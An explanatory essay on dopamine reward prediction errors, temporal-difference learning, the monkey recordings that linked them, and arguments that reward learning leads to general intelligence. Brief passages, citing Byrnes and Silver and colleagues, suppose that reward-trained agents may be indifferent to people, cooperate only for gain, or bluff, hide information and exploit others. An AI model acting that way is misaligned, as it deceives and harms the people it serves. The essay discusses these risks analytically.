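# Does dopamine's role in learning constrain how artificial agents should learn values?

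## Reward, value and prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain nerve cells release to influence other nerve cells. The dopamine neurons that matter most for learning are in the midbrain and send their fibres to the striatum, a deeper part of the forebrain that helps to select and learn actions. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the 1990s, recordings from monkeys showed dopamine neurons firing much like the error signal in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that computer scientists had already developed. If brains learn what is worth pursuing by a method that programs can also run, perhaps studying the brain can help people build artificial agents. How much it can help depends on what is meant by a few ordinary words that have become technical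 terms, especially "value".

### The parts of a reward learner

*Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), describes an agent that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a single number called the reward, which is high for good events and low for bad ones. The reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards. In a chess program, it might be a line of code that gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. In an animal, innate circuits do this job. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, places these circuits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem in the new version of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In his examples, they treat pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

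A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can be a simple lookup table or a long search through possible moves, and it can involve chance. As Sutton and Barto point out, the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour, so anything else inside the agent affects the world only through the policy.

A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state. Standing in a queue for food brings no immediate reward, but it has a high value because food usually follows. Values depend on rewards, since without rewards there would be nothing to estimate. But a sensible agent chooses actions by value, because the action with the best immediate reward may lead to a state with little reward to follow. Values are also much harder to obtain than rewards, because the agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values, and keep re-estimating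 them, from all its experience.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with noughts and crosses. The learner keeps a table with one number for every possible position, which is its estimate of the chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost or drawn positions get 0, and all the others start at 0.5. The learner usually moves to the available position with the highest number, but occasionally moves at random to try other positions. After each non-random move, it shifts the number for the earlier position slightly towards the number for the later one. Over many games, the numbers become good estimates of the chance of winning against the opponent it has been playing, even though the learner is never taught any strategy.

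Most versions of the value function also discount, which means that they count a distant reward for less than a near one. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and the value of a state is the expected sum

r(now) + γ·r(one step on) + γ²·r(two steps on) + …

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and when γ is 0.5, it counts for about a thousandth as much. Discounting keeps the sum of future rewards finite when a task has no end. If the task does end, γ can be 1, which means the agent does not discount.

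Many reinforcement learners have an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, stresses that the critic estimates the reward a person will collect under their current policy, lapses included, and that someone who behaved ideally in the same situation might expect far more. The same error signal trains both the critic and the actor. When an outcome is better than the critic estimated, the critic raises its estimate for the state just left, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action just taken.

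### Two rules for learning from error

The idea that error drives learning came from experiments on animals. Early researchers assumed that an animal would connect a cue with food if the two occurred close together in time. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount how Leon Kamin overturned this assumption with an effect called blocking. Kamin first trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome. He then presented a new cue alongside the old one, followed by the same outcome. The rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, even though it occurred close in time to the outcome, because the old cue had already led them to expect that outcome.

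Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built this into a formula in 1972. For a single cue it reads

change in V = α × (r − V)

where V is the reward that the cue leads the animal to predict, r is the reward that arrives, and α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the reward prediction error, the reward obtained minus the reward predicted. Take α as 0.5 and let every trial end in a reward of 1. V then goes from 0 to 0.5, to 0.75, to 0.875, and each step is half the size of the last because less surprise remains. When several cues appear together, V stands for their combined prediction, and that accounts for blocking: if the old cue already predicts the whole reward, the bracket is zero and the new cue gains nothing.

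Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, observe that the Rescorla-Wagner rule amounts to a weighted average of past rewards. With α at 0.5, the latest reward carries half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The rule also ignores the order of events within a trial, so it cannot explain second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned that a tone means food, and the experimenter then shows it a light followed by the tone, with no food. The dog comes to respond to the light. Under the rule it should not, because r was 0 on every trial that included the light.

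Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference (TD) learning in the 1980s partly to deal with this. They divided the trial into moments, each with its own value, and had the learner predict all the reward still to come instead of the reward at the end of the trial. If the learner's values are accurate, the value of the present state should equal the reward that arrives now plus the discounted value of the next state. The TD error, δ (delta), is the difference between the two.

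δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

The learner then adds α × δ to V(now). At the last moment of a trial no further reward is due, so V(next) is 0 and the error reduces to r − V, the Rescorla-Wagner error. The newer rule adds only the term γ·V(next), which lets the learner use its next prediction in place of reward that has not yet come, and so correct one prediction with another. When the dog sees the light and then hears the tone, the tone already has a high value, so the error is positive and the light's value rises without any food.

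### A worked example

Suppose a tone sounds, a short delay follows, and then a drop of juice brings a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, so there is no discounting, and let the end of the trial have a value of 0. V(cue) and V(delay) both start at 0.

On trial 1, the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 when the cue ends and the delay begins, so V(cue) stays at 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(delay) rises by half of that, to 0.5. The learner now expects some reward during the delay but still expects none at the cue.

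The TD rule first differs from its predecessor on trial 2. When the cue ends and the delay begins, there is again no juice, but the learner has moved from a state valued at 0 to one valued at 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(cue) rises to 0.25 before the juice arrives. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(delay) rises to 0.75.

There is one more moment to consider, the onset of the tone itself. Let the waiting period before the tone have a fixed value of 0, on the ground that the tone comes unpredictably after long stretches in which nothing happens. (This is a simplification. A learner with no discounting at all that kept updating this value too would in the end expect the juice even while waiting.) The error when the tone starts is then just V(cue) as it stands at that point. Carrying the arithmetic forward gives these figures:

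| Trial | Error when tone starts | Error when delay starts | Error when juice arrives | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.969 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With practice, the error moves from the juice, through the delay, to the tone. On every trial the three errors add up to 1, the size of the reward, apart from rounding, so practice changes only when in the trial the surprise occurs. Bech and colleagues describe this in terms of slope, with the moment-to-moment TD error approximating the rate at which value changes. In a trained learner, value jumps from 0 to 1 when the tone sounds and stays level until the juice.

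If the experimenter withholds the juice from the trained learner, the error at the moment the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and V(delay) falls to 0.5. On the next trial, the step from cue to delay gives an error of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the tone's value begins to fall too. Juice that arrives without a tone before it gives an error of +1, because nothing predicted it.

The example gives the delay a value of its own, separate from the tone's, so it assumes the learner can tell how much time has passed since the tone. *SSCC TD*, a paper on how such models represent stimuli, describes the most influential version of this idea, the complete serial compound, which breaks a stimulus into a string of momentary components and treats each as a separate stimulus. The modeller has to choose these components, because the formula for δ does not specify them, and different choices lead to different predictions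 about when the errors should occur.

### Two meanings of "value"

So far, "value" has meant expected future reward. In everyday speech, a person's values are what the person cares about and tries to bring about. These two senses can differ, but they are easy to confuse, especially since Sutton and Barto's textbook makes maximising total reward the agent's sole objective.

Many people will not try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains this in terms of reinforcement learning. The person's reward function would rate taking the drug as good, but they decide by weighing up plans with their learned value function, which rates it as bad. Some people go further and interfere with the reward itself. A person with a drinking problem may take disulfiram, which makes alcohol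 unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blunts the effect of opioids.

A function trained to predict reward can give a low rating to a very rewarding drug, because prediction errors correct the estimates only for situations that the learner has been through. In the worked example, V(delay) was 0 before the first trial, although juice was on its way. Someone who has never taken the drug is in a similar position. Their estimate comes from other experience, such as what they have seen and heard of addicts, and prediction errors would start to revise it only when they took a first dose.

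For many real drugs, the refusal may well be simply good forecasting. Addiction tends to bring years of misery, so an accurate estimate of long-run reward might be low, and the drug would then have low value in both senses. To separate the two senses, imagine a drug that delivers intense reward for life, with no withdrawal and no shortage of supply. An accurate forecast of reward would favour taking it, but a parent who cares about their children might still refuse. That parent would value something other than the quantity their reward function computes. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses addiction to make the related point that if learning from reward guaranteed that reward became one's goal, one's own learning algorithm could force one into addiction.

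It helps to use "value function" for the forecast and "values", or "what an agent cares about", for the aims. Neither the forecast nor the aims determine what is good for the agent. Zhu treats that as a separate question and argues that no measurement of a brain, or of a program's internal reward signal, can answer it without a further argument about what makes someone better off.

### Three readings of "constrain"

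The claim that dopamine's role in learning constrains artificial agents can mean different things, and each would need different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that any capable learner must work this way. Supporting it would take an argument, perhaps a mathematical one, that rules out the alternatives, and a single capable learner that worked some other way would refute it. "This way" is also ambiguous, because a learner could need rewards without needing a value function, or need a value function without needing TD errors to train it. Sutton and Barto say that estimating values is not strictly necessary. Genetic algorithms, for example, try out many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. When a policy wins a game of noughts and crosses, such a method credits the whole policy, including moves that never came up in play.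 Sutton and Barto regard this as a waste of information in most cases, but showing that a method is inefficient is not enough to show that a capable learner must work differently.

A more modest reading is that the brain's success is evidence for TD methods. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), of the AI company DeepMind, make the general argument in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They say that a general intelligence could be designed in a vast number of ways, of which probably very few work, and that the human brain was, when they wrote, the only existing proof that any does. In their view, finding a known algorithm in the brain strongly supports the idea that it could plausibly be part of a general intelligence, and gives engineers a reason to persist with it when its results disappoint. But they call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". This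 reading needs evidence that dopamine carries a TD error rather than merely resembling one in simple experiments, that animals learn well because of that signal, and that the benefit carries over to machines. It also matters how far the match between the brain and the algorithm was a coincidence. Computer scientists did not arrive at TD methods wholly independently of the brain, because the methods grew out of the study of animal conditioning, as Hassabis and colleagues recount.

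The remaining reading is about safety: departing from the human design is risky because humans are the only known capable learners that often end up caring about others for their own sake. Byrnes gives one version of this argument. He holds that more than 95% of people have innate social drives, which make kindness and following norms rewarding in themselves. An agent trained on rewards such as exam results or steps walked would lack these drives, and he expects it to be indifferent to people and to cooperate only as long as doing so benefited it. He grants that today's language models seem fairly kind, and attributes this to the human writing they learned from.

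Experiments on how fast or how well an agent learns would do little to settle this claim. An agent could beat every human at every task without using TD errors, which would refute the necessity reading but leave the worry about safety unchanged. Supporting the safety reading requires evidence about whether human concern for others comes from the reward function, the rule that learns from it, upbringing, or some combination of them. It also requires reason to think that the same ingredient would have the same effect in a machine. Byrnes himself says that nobody yet knows how the relevant part of the human reward function works.

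## How dopamine recordings were matched to temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning was developed before there was evidence that brains use anything like it, and it comes partly from psychology. Around 1900, Edward Thorndike timed cats as they learned to escape from boxes and concluded that animals repeat actions that have satisfying results. Ivan Pavlov found that dogs come to salivate at a signal that regularly precedes food. Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 rule made prediction error central to explaining this kind of learning, and Sutton and Barto built on it. Schultz, Dayan and Montague brought the match with dopamine to a wide scientific readership in their 1997 paper *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, where they wrote that data on animal behaviour had originally inspired the algorithm.

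TD learning also drew on engineering. The Society for Neuroscience's *Wolfram Schultz*, a memoir by the physiologist who made the recordings, traces part of the idea to Harry Klopf, Sutton and Barto's mentor. Klopf had taken an interest in the Bellman equation, which comes from the mathematics of control and relates the value of a state to the reward available now and the value of what follows. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM used TD learning to train a backgammon program that played at a high standard. The algorithm already worked before anyone matched it to the dopamine recordings, so it did not come from dopamine research. But Schultz overstates its independence from biology when he describes such algorithms as "designed from scratch based mainly on insight", since they drew a good deal on experiments with rats and dogs.

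This history affects how much we can conclude from the match. Sutton and Barto wanted a rule that would reproduce conditioning, so it is unsurprising that their rule describes animals in conditioning experiments. But the behavioural data did not require one group of cells to signal the error term, the difference between obtained and predicted reward, as a separate quantity. A brain could in principle show blocking without such cells. They were found by someone who was not looking for them, and their discovery was new evidence.

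### Schultz's monkeys

Schultz wanted to understand Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine cells die and movement becomes difficult. According to *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021), he expected the cells to fire as a monkey moved, but his early recordings showed only modest changes around movement. He then tried a simpler task, in which the door of a small box snapped open and the monkey could reach in for a raisin or a piece of apple. Less than a tenth of a second after the door opened, the dopamine cells fired a burst of a few extra impulses. This happened in more than half the cells he recorded in the substantia nigra, a midbrain area, and in more than 90% of those in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area.

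The burst could have reflected the sight of the door, the start of the reach or the food. To separate these, Schultz and Ranulfo Romo covered the box so that the monkey could reach in whenever it liked but could not see inside, and they fixed the food to a wire that registered touch. The cells fired when the hand touched food, but not while the arm was moving or when the hand touched a bare wire. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski reviewed these experiments in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (1996) before modelling them, and reported that over 80% of the cells showed this pattern. When the opening door prompted the reach, however, 77% of the cells fired at the door and did not respond to the food.

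Schultz's laboratory used a standard conditioning experiment to investigate why dopamine cells, which seemed to signal reward, sometimes did not respond to it. A small light came on, the monkey reached for a lever and pressed it, and a drop of juice arrived half a second later. Early in training, the cells fired in response to the juice and hardly at all to the light. After several days, they fired in response to the light, and the juice no longer changed their activity. Juice given outside any task and without a cue still produced a strong burst of firing.

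The researchers noticed the third part of the pattern by accident. Schultz recalls that one morning in 1989, he and his colleague Tomas Ljungberg were telling each other jokes and didn't notice that the monkey was making mistakes, for which it got no juice. On those trials the cells went quiet for a couple of hundred milliseconds, exactly when the juice would have come. They then withheld juice on purpose after correct responses and saw the same dip. Nothing in the room changes at that moment, so the dip must depend on some record in the brain of when the juice was due.

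The recordings match the errors in the worked example, which were +1 for unannounced juice, 0 for predicted juice and −1 for missing juice. Schultz did not yet have the framework of prediction errors. During a sabbatical in Cambridge in 1993, he asked the psychologist Anthony Dickinson what kind of learning might depend on reward being unpredictable. Dickinson opened an undergraduate textbook to a half-page passage on Rescorla and Wagner.

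### The model of 1996

Peter Dayan, a mathematician, was looking for real-world evidence of the prediction error, and Gadye reports that he found Schultz's data "perfect". Dayan had been suggesting since 1992, with Read Montague, Terrence Sejnowski and others, that cells with widely branching fibres, such as dopamine neurons, might broadcast prediction errors to the rest of the brain.

Montague and colleagues' 1996 model has a single unit, P, which represents a small group of dopamine neurons. P adds two inputs: the current reward and a signal from the cortex that carries the latest change in predicted future reward. The sum is the TD error. P sends this number to all connections, and each one that was active a moment earlier grows stronger or weaker in proportion to it. To keep time, the model uses a representation called the complete serial compound, which has one connection per time step.

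Montague and colleagues simulated the light-and-juice experiment with the light at step 41 and the reward at step 54. Over about 60 trials, the largest error shifted from the reward to the light, and whenever they withheld the reward, the error went negative at the step where the reward had been due. In the model, as in the worked example, the error moves back through the steps in between. The recordings had not shown a burst moving gradually backwards. They answered that the error is spread thinly over many steps in the middle of training, so the response of a cell that registers only larger changes would seem to jump from juice to light. That may be right, but it meant that the absence of an intermediate burst could not count as evidence against the model.

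A more demanding comparison involved two cues. In one of Schultz's tasks, an instruction light told the monkey which lever to press, and a trigger light exactly one second later told it to go. After training, dopamine cells fired at the instruction light but not at the trigger. When the trigger instead came after an unpredictable delay of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, the cells fired at both lights. The temporal-difference model reproduced both results, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not account for this effect of timing. In the model, a trigger that always comes ten steps after the instruction is fully predictable by the end of training, so it produces no error. If the trigger can come nine, ten or eleven steps later, its timing is never fully predictable, so some error remains.

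The paper also predicted how people would choose between two decks of cards, A and B, when each card's reward depends on how many of the last 40 choices came from deck A. Drawing often from A makes B pay better. The best long-run plan is to draw from A about 80% of the time and collect B's high payments on the rest. But a learner that compares the decks one card at a time switches to B when B pays more, which lowers B's payments, so it ends up near the point where the two decks pay the same. Across a wide range of settings, the model drew from A on 30% to 41% of choices. In preliminary experiments, most people also settled near that point, and only a minority found the better plan.

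This result gives only limited support for TD learning. For the card task, the modellers set the discount factor γ to 0, which reduces the TD error to the Rescorla-Wagner error. The human data were also preliminary, and other theories could explain why people match their choices to recent payoffs. But if the model is right about the card task, the brain's method can leave a person with far less reward than was available, so an algorithm's use in the brain does not show that it finds the best policy.

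Montague and colleagues also applied the model to cases where something other than a reward drives the dopamine signal. Rats will press a bar repeatedly if each press sends a current through an electrode near their dopamine cells. In the model, the current acts as a large positive error, so the value of pressing rises even though no food arrives. Cocaine prolongs the action of dopamine, which would make the error appear larger than it is and inflate the value of the cues that precede the drug. If those cues later appear without the drug, the model predicts that dopamine release will fall below its usual level. Measurements after withdrawal from cocaine, morphine and alcohol fitted this prediction, but results for amphetamine conflicted.

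Montague recalled in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013) that journals rejected the paper seven times before it was published.

### What the 1997 paper added

The following year, Schultz, Dayan and Montague published a review that presented the recordings alongside the equation, using mostly data already in print. One figure showed dopamine cells firing when juice came without warning. After training, the cells fired at the cue instead of the juice, and their firing dipped when the juice failed to come.

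Schultz and colleagues also stated two predictions that depend on the TD form of the error. If several cues lead up to a reward, the burst should move to the earliest cue that reliably predicts it. And if a monkey has learned that one light precedes a second light, which precedes juice, then leaving out the second light should cause a dip when it was due, even though that light was never a reward. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, errors concern only the reward at the end of the trial. In his memoir, Schultz grants that a burst at a cue might be compatible with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but he gives more weight to the fact that this burst disappears once an earlier cue predicts the later one.

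The TD error could also help animals learn which actions to take. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and reach the dead end only many steps later, so it needs some way to tell which step was the mistake. Once the rat has reasonable estimates of the value of each place, a step towards a worse place immediately produces a negative error. Schultz and colleagues proposed that animals could learn to repeat actions that coincide with a rise in dopamine and avoid those that coincide with a fall, so the same signal would train both the critic and the actor.

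### Tests of the match

Several experiments tested the idea over the next sixteen years. In 1998 Schultz's laboratory reported the first, which concerned timing. It recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that saw two pictures, touched a lever below one of them, and received juice one second later if they had chosen correctly. With unfamiliar pictures, the monkeys needed about 12 trials on average to learn which one earned juice. The cells responded most strongly to the juice at the start, firing at almost three times their background rate, and responded less as the monkeys learned. After errors, when no juice came, 28 of 40 cells fired less, starting about a tenth of a second after the juice would have arrived.

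The experimenters then used familiar pictures and changed when the juice came. When it came half a second late, 9 of 14 cells dipped at the usual time and 8 of the 14 fired when it arrived. When it came half a second early, 6 of 8 cells fired at the early juice and then showed no dip at the usual time. The 1996 model had predicted such a dip, because its string of time steps, the complete serial compound, continues whether or not the reward has already come. Montague and colleagues had warned that this prediction depended on how they represented time, while the predicted burst at the new time did not. The result was therefore evidence against the complete serial compound but not against the error formula. A learner that treats the juice as the end of the trial would no longer expect juice at the usual time, so it would produce no dip.

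The blocking test examined the alternative explanation that dopamine cells respond to any cue that has often occurred together with reward. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, adapted Kamin's experiment for monkeys. They first taught the animals that picture A led to juice and picture B did not. Then they showed A with a new picture, X, and B with a new picture, Y, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y came before juice equally often, but A already predicted the juice, so it was a surprise only after B and Y. Finally, they showed X and Y alone, without juice.

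| Measure | X (juice already predicted) | Y (juice a surprise) |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that fired at the juice early in training with the pairs, of 38 | 9 | 19 |
| Median time spent licking after the picture appeared alone | 0 ms | 323 ms |
| Cells that fired at this picture and not at the other, of 85 | 0 | 39 |
| Cells that dipped when no juice followed, of 85 | 1 | 30 |

The monkeys had looked at X, so they had not simply missed it. Of the 85 cells, 16 fired at both pictures, which seems to conflict with the theory. But 13 of those 16 had also fired at B before B had ever led to juice, and Waelti and colleagues suggest that the cells were reacting to a resemblance between the pictures. The experiment makes it hard to argue that pairing a picture with reward is enough for the monkeys to learn about it or for the cells to respond to it. It provides less support for TD learning over its predecessor,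 the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which also predicts blocking.

In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) tested whether the size of the dopamine burst follows the size of the error. They recorded single cells while animals learned by trial and error when to make an eye movement for juice. The firing reflected the current reward minus a weighted average of earlier rewards. This is the Rescorla-Wagner error, so the match was quantitative, but it held only for outcomes that were better than expected.

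One likely reason is that dopamine cells fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed that this asymmetry can mislead experimenters. If juice follows a cue on half of all trials, the error is +0.5 when it comes and −0.5 when it does not, which should average to zero. But if the cells can show only a fifth of the negative error, +0.5 and −0.1 average to +0.2, and the cells appear to signal something extra. Errors also move back towards the cue over successive trials, and averaging many trials can then produce activity that climbs steadily through the delay. Another group had observed such a climb and interpreted it as a signal of uncertainty, but Niv and colleagues argued that ordinary TD errors would produce it too. Their account keeps the TD theory consistent with the recordings,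 but it also means that the firing rate of these cells is not a direct readout of δ.

All of these studies were correlational, so they could not rule out that the cells report an error that some other part of the brain uses for learning. Eshel, Tian and Uchida (2013), in *Opening the black box*, point out that nobody had tested whether the dopamine signal was sufficient for this kind of learning. To test this, experimenters had to create the signal themselves. Optogenetics made that possible by letting them give chosen cells a light-sensitive protein and then switch the cells on with pulses of light.

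Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, studied blocking, in which rats normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward. The experimenters activated the rats' dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived, a moment when the cells would normally stay quiet, and the rats then learned about the new cue as if the reward had been a surprise. This is the strongest of the tests because it shows that the burst can cause learning as well as accompany it. It does not show how the brain sets the size of a natural burst, so dopamine could still trigger learning for some other reason, a possibility that later work has pursued.

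### How far the match reached by 2013

The Rescorla-Wagner rule would have predicted the results on blocking and on the size of the burst almost as well as TD learning does. The evidence for the temporal part of the theory was mainly the shift of responses to the earliest cue and the timing of bursts and dips. These were recorded in simple tasks, mostly in well-trained monkeys working for food or juice signaled by one or two lights or pictures. The model also depends on an assumption about how the brain represents a stimulus over time, and Schultz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that almost nothing was known about this.

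They were also cautious about how much an animal could learn from a single number. The same burst followed apple and juice, so it carried no information about which reward had arrived. They noted that an animal learning from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They thought that such a learner might cope only where the choices were few, and that other parts of the brain must keep track of what each reward is. Another limitation was that unpleasant events, such as puffs of air to the hand and drops of salty water, did not produce the usual burst. Schultz admits in the Society for Neuroscience memoir that he set aside some reports of responses to unpleasant events because he had no good interpretation of them. He also concedes that the error signal does not explain the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, the question he had started with.

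The papers' largest omission, and the one that matters most for building an agent, is an account of where reward comes from. Both papers' equations take reward as a given quantity, r. Montague and colleagues set it to 1 at a chosen time step, and the experimenters could count on juice as a reward because they had kept the monkeys short of water. Schultz and colleagues remarked that the designer's goals determine what counts as reward in engineered systems. They offered no comparable account for animals, and the recordings could not provide one because they measured responses to juice that the brain already treated as good.

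## The view that brains and machines share one learning method that agents should use

Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, and David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, have made the best-known case that learning from reward is a general route to intelligence. They argue mostly from what an agent needs to pursue reward in a complicated world. They use brains as examples, but dopamine plays no part in their argument, so anyone who wants to base it on the dopamine recordings has to justify that link separately.

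### From one reward to many abilities

The case starts from the reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto's textbook, which holds that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single reward number can reflect trade-offs between several objectives, include a penalty for risk, or come from a person clicking a thumbs-up. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, discusses the alternative of vector rewards, which give each objective its own number. Combining the objectives into one number requires deciding how much of one is worth how much of another, which can be the hardest part of stating a goal.

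*Reward is enough* adds a hypothesis about what happens when an agent pursues any one such goal: "Intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward." Silver and colleagues mean that a single ordinary reward would call for all the abilities at once in a rich enough environment. The hypothesis would be trivial if designers could pick a separate reward for each ability, such as one for naming objects and another for grammatical sentences. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, hide them, remember where they are and mislead rivals about the hiding places. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might need to understand tides, make tools, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company to collect pebbles. They conclude that whether intelligence emerges may not depend much on which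 reward the agent gets.

Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent", meaning that it doesn't specify how the agent works. They also conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward would, in a rich environment, develop general intelligence in practice. Their main example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of these together, receiving a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The same algorithm also learned chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues doubt that imitation could do as much, since a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester. But they offer no guarantee about how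 much experience a reward learner would need.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. That criticism seems fair for the first hypothesis. Almost any behaviour can be redescribed as maximising some reward, so the squirrel example illustrates the idea without testing it. The conjecture about trial and error is more testable, and the game-playing programs support it, though only in closed worlds with exact rules and a clear winner.

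### Learning from experience

By 2025 researchers in the same programme had to account for a different rival, the large language model. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained in simulators never progressed to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards, while language models learned from human writing and managed a far wider range of tasks. But they think the field's shift to language models sacrificed the agent's ability to discover things for itself. They expect imitation to reach a limit, because the best human data is nearly used up and doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They write that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement of this.

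Their best example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Theorem proving is a favourable case, since it is very hard to get an invalid proof past a proof checker. AlphaProof also shows that a system can start with human data and still learn from experience.

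Silver and Sutton want agents to live in long streams of experience, as animals do, instead of short conversations after which they forget almost everything. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and accept a short-term setback for a later benefit. They also want rewards to be grounded, which means measuring the results of an agent's actions. In the usual setup, an expert looks at a proposed cake recipe and rates it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. Relying on the expert's rating limits the agent, because it can never learn that a recipe the expert dislikes is delicious.

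Both have since founded companies to pursue this. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, which also reports that he compared human data to a fossil fuel and self-taught systems to a renewable one in *Wired*. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he says his company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its valuation at $5 billion in September, which reflects investors' confidence rather than whether the method works. Sutton has started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator,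 and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. If they are right about the world's complexity, success at Go is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because a Go simulator leaves out nothing that matters to the game.

### What the case takes from brains

In the 2021 paper, Silver and colleagues describe a squirrel's brain as a "decision-making system" that receives sensations from the body and sends motor commands to it. They argue that maximising reward is the problem intelligence solves, and say of methods for solving it that "one might then expect to find such methods in natural intelligence". They suggest that evolution, by selecting for reproductive success, may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that trial-and-error learning from an internal reward may explain how that brain develops into an adult's.

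These remarks apply the theory to brains, which should show signs of reward maximisation if it is the right account of intelligence. Neither paper mentions dopamine or argues that machines should use TD learning because brains do. In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that their agents would have a continuous life, as humans and other animals do, but they have no general preference for copying people and expect machines to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

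### Whether two searches found the same method

Others might add a biological argument that TD learning is probably the right way to learn from reward, because evolution arrived at TD errors over hundreds of millions of years and engineers arrived at them over a few decades. Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind made a cautious version of this argument when they treated an algorithm's presence in the brain as support for its place in a general intelligence.

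A learning method shared by brains and machines is more likely to be especially good if the two searches that found it were independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds a given method half the time if the method is especially good and a tenth of the time if it is not. One discovery then favours "especially good" by 5 to 1, and two independent discoveries favour it by 25 to 1. But if the second searcher copied the first, the second discovery would have happened whether or not the method was especially good, so the evidence still favours it by only 5 to 1.

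The match between brains and machines is only partly independent evidence for a shared learning method. Sutton and Barto drew on animal experiments for the idea of learning from prediction error, so agreement on that idea should count as about one piece of evidence rather than two. Schultz wasn't looking for cells that signal the error when he found them, so that part of the match counts for more.

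The argument from convergence also has a selection problem, because engineers have invented many learning methods and the one that matched the dopamine recordings became famous for matching. Engineers also didn't settle on that method. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that the usual way of training language models on human ratings "side-stepped the need for value functions", because human experts supplied the judgments that a critic would otherwise have had to learn. Anyone arguing from convergence has to count these departures as well as the match.

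TD learning's record in games is direct evidence about machines, and it doesn't depend on dopamine research. The brain can add evidence about learning in the open world, where results from games are least informative. Humans and other animals learn there from a modest amount of experience, but they also use many other mechanisms, so it remains unclear how much of their success is due to the error signal.

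Even perfect independence would not settle which rewards to use. If the drop of juice in the earlier worked example became a round pebble, every figure in the table would stay the same. Silver and colleagues in effect rely on this when they argue that many different rewards could produce similar abilities. If they are right, we can infer little about an agent's reward from its abilities. The abilities they list include anticipating and influencing others, and sometimes bluffing or hiding information. An agent could use these skills to look after people or to exploit them, with the same learning rule in both cases. Whoever builds the agent therefore needs a separate account of where its rewards should come from.

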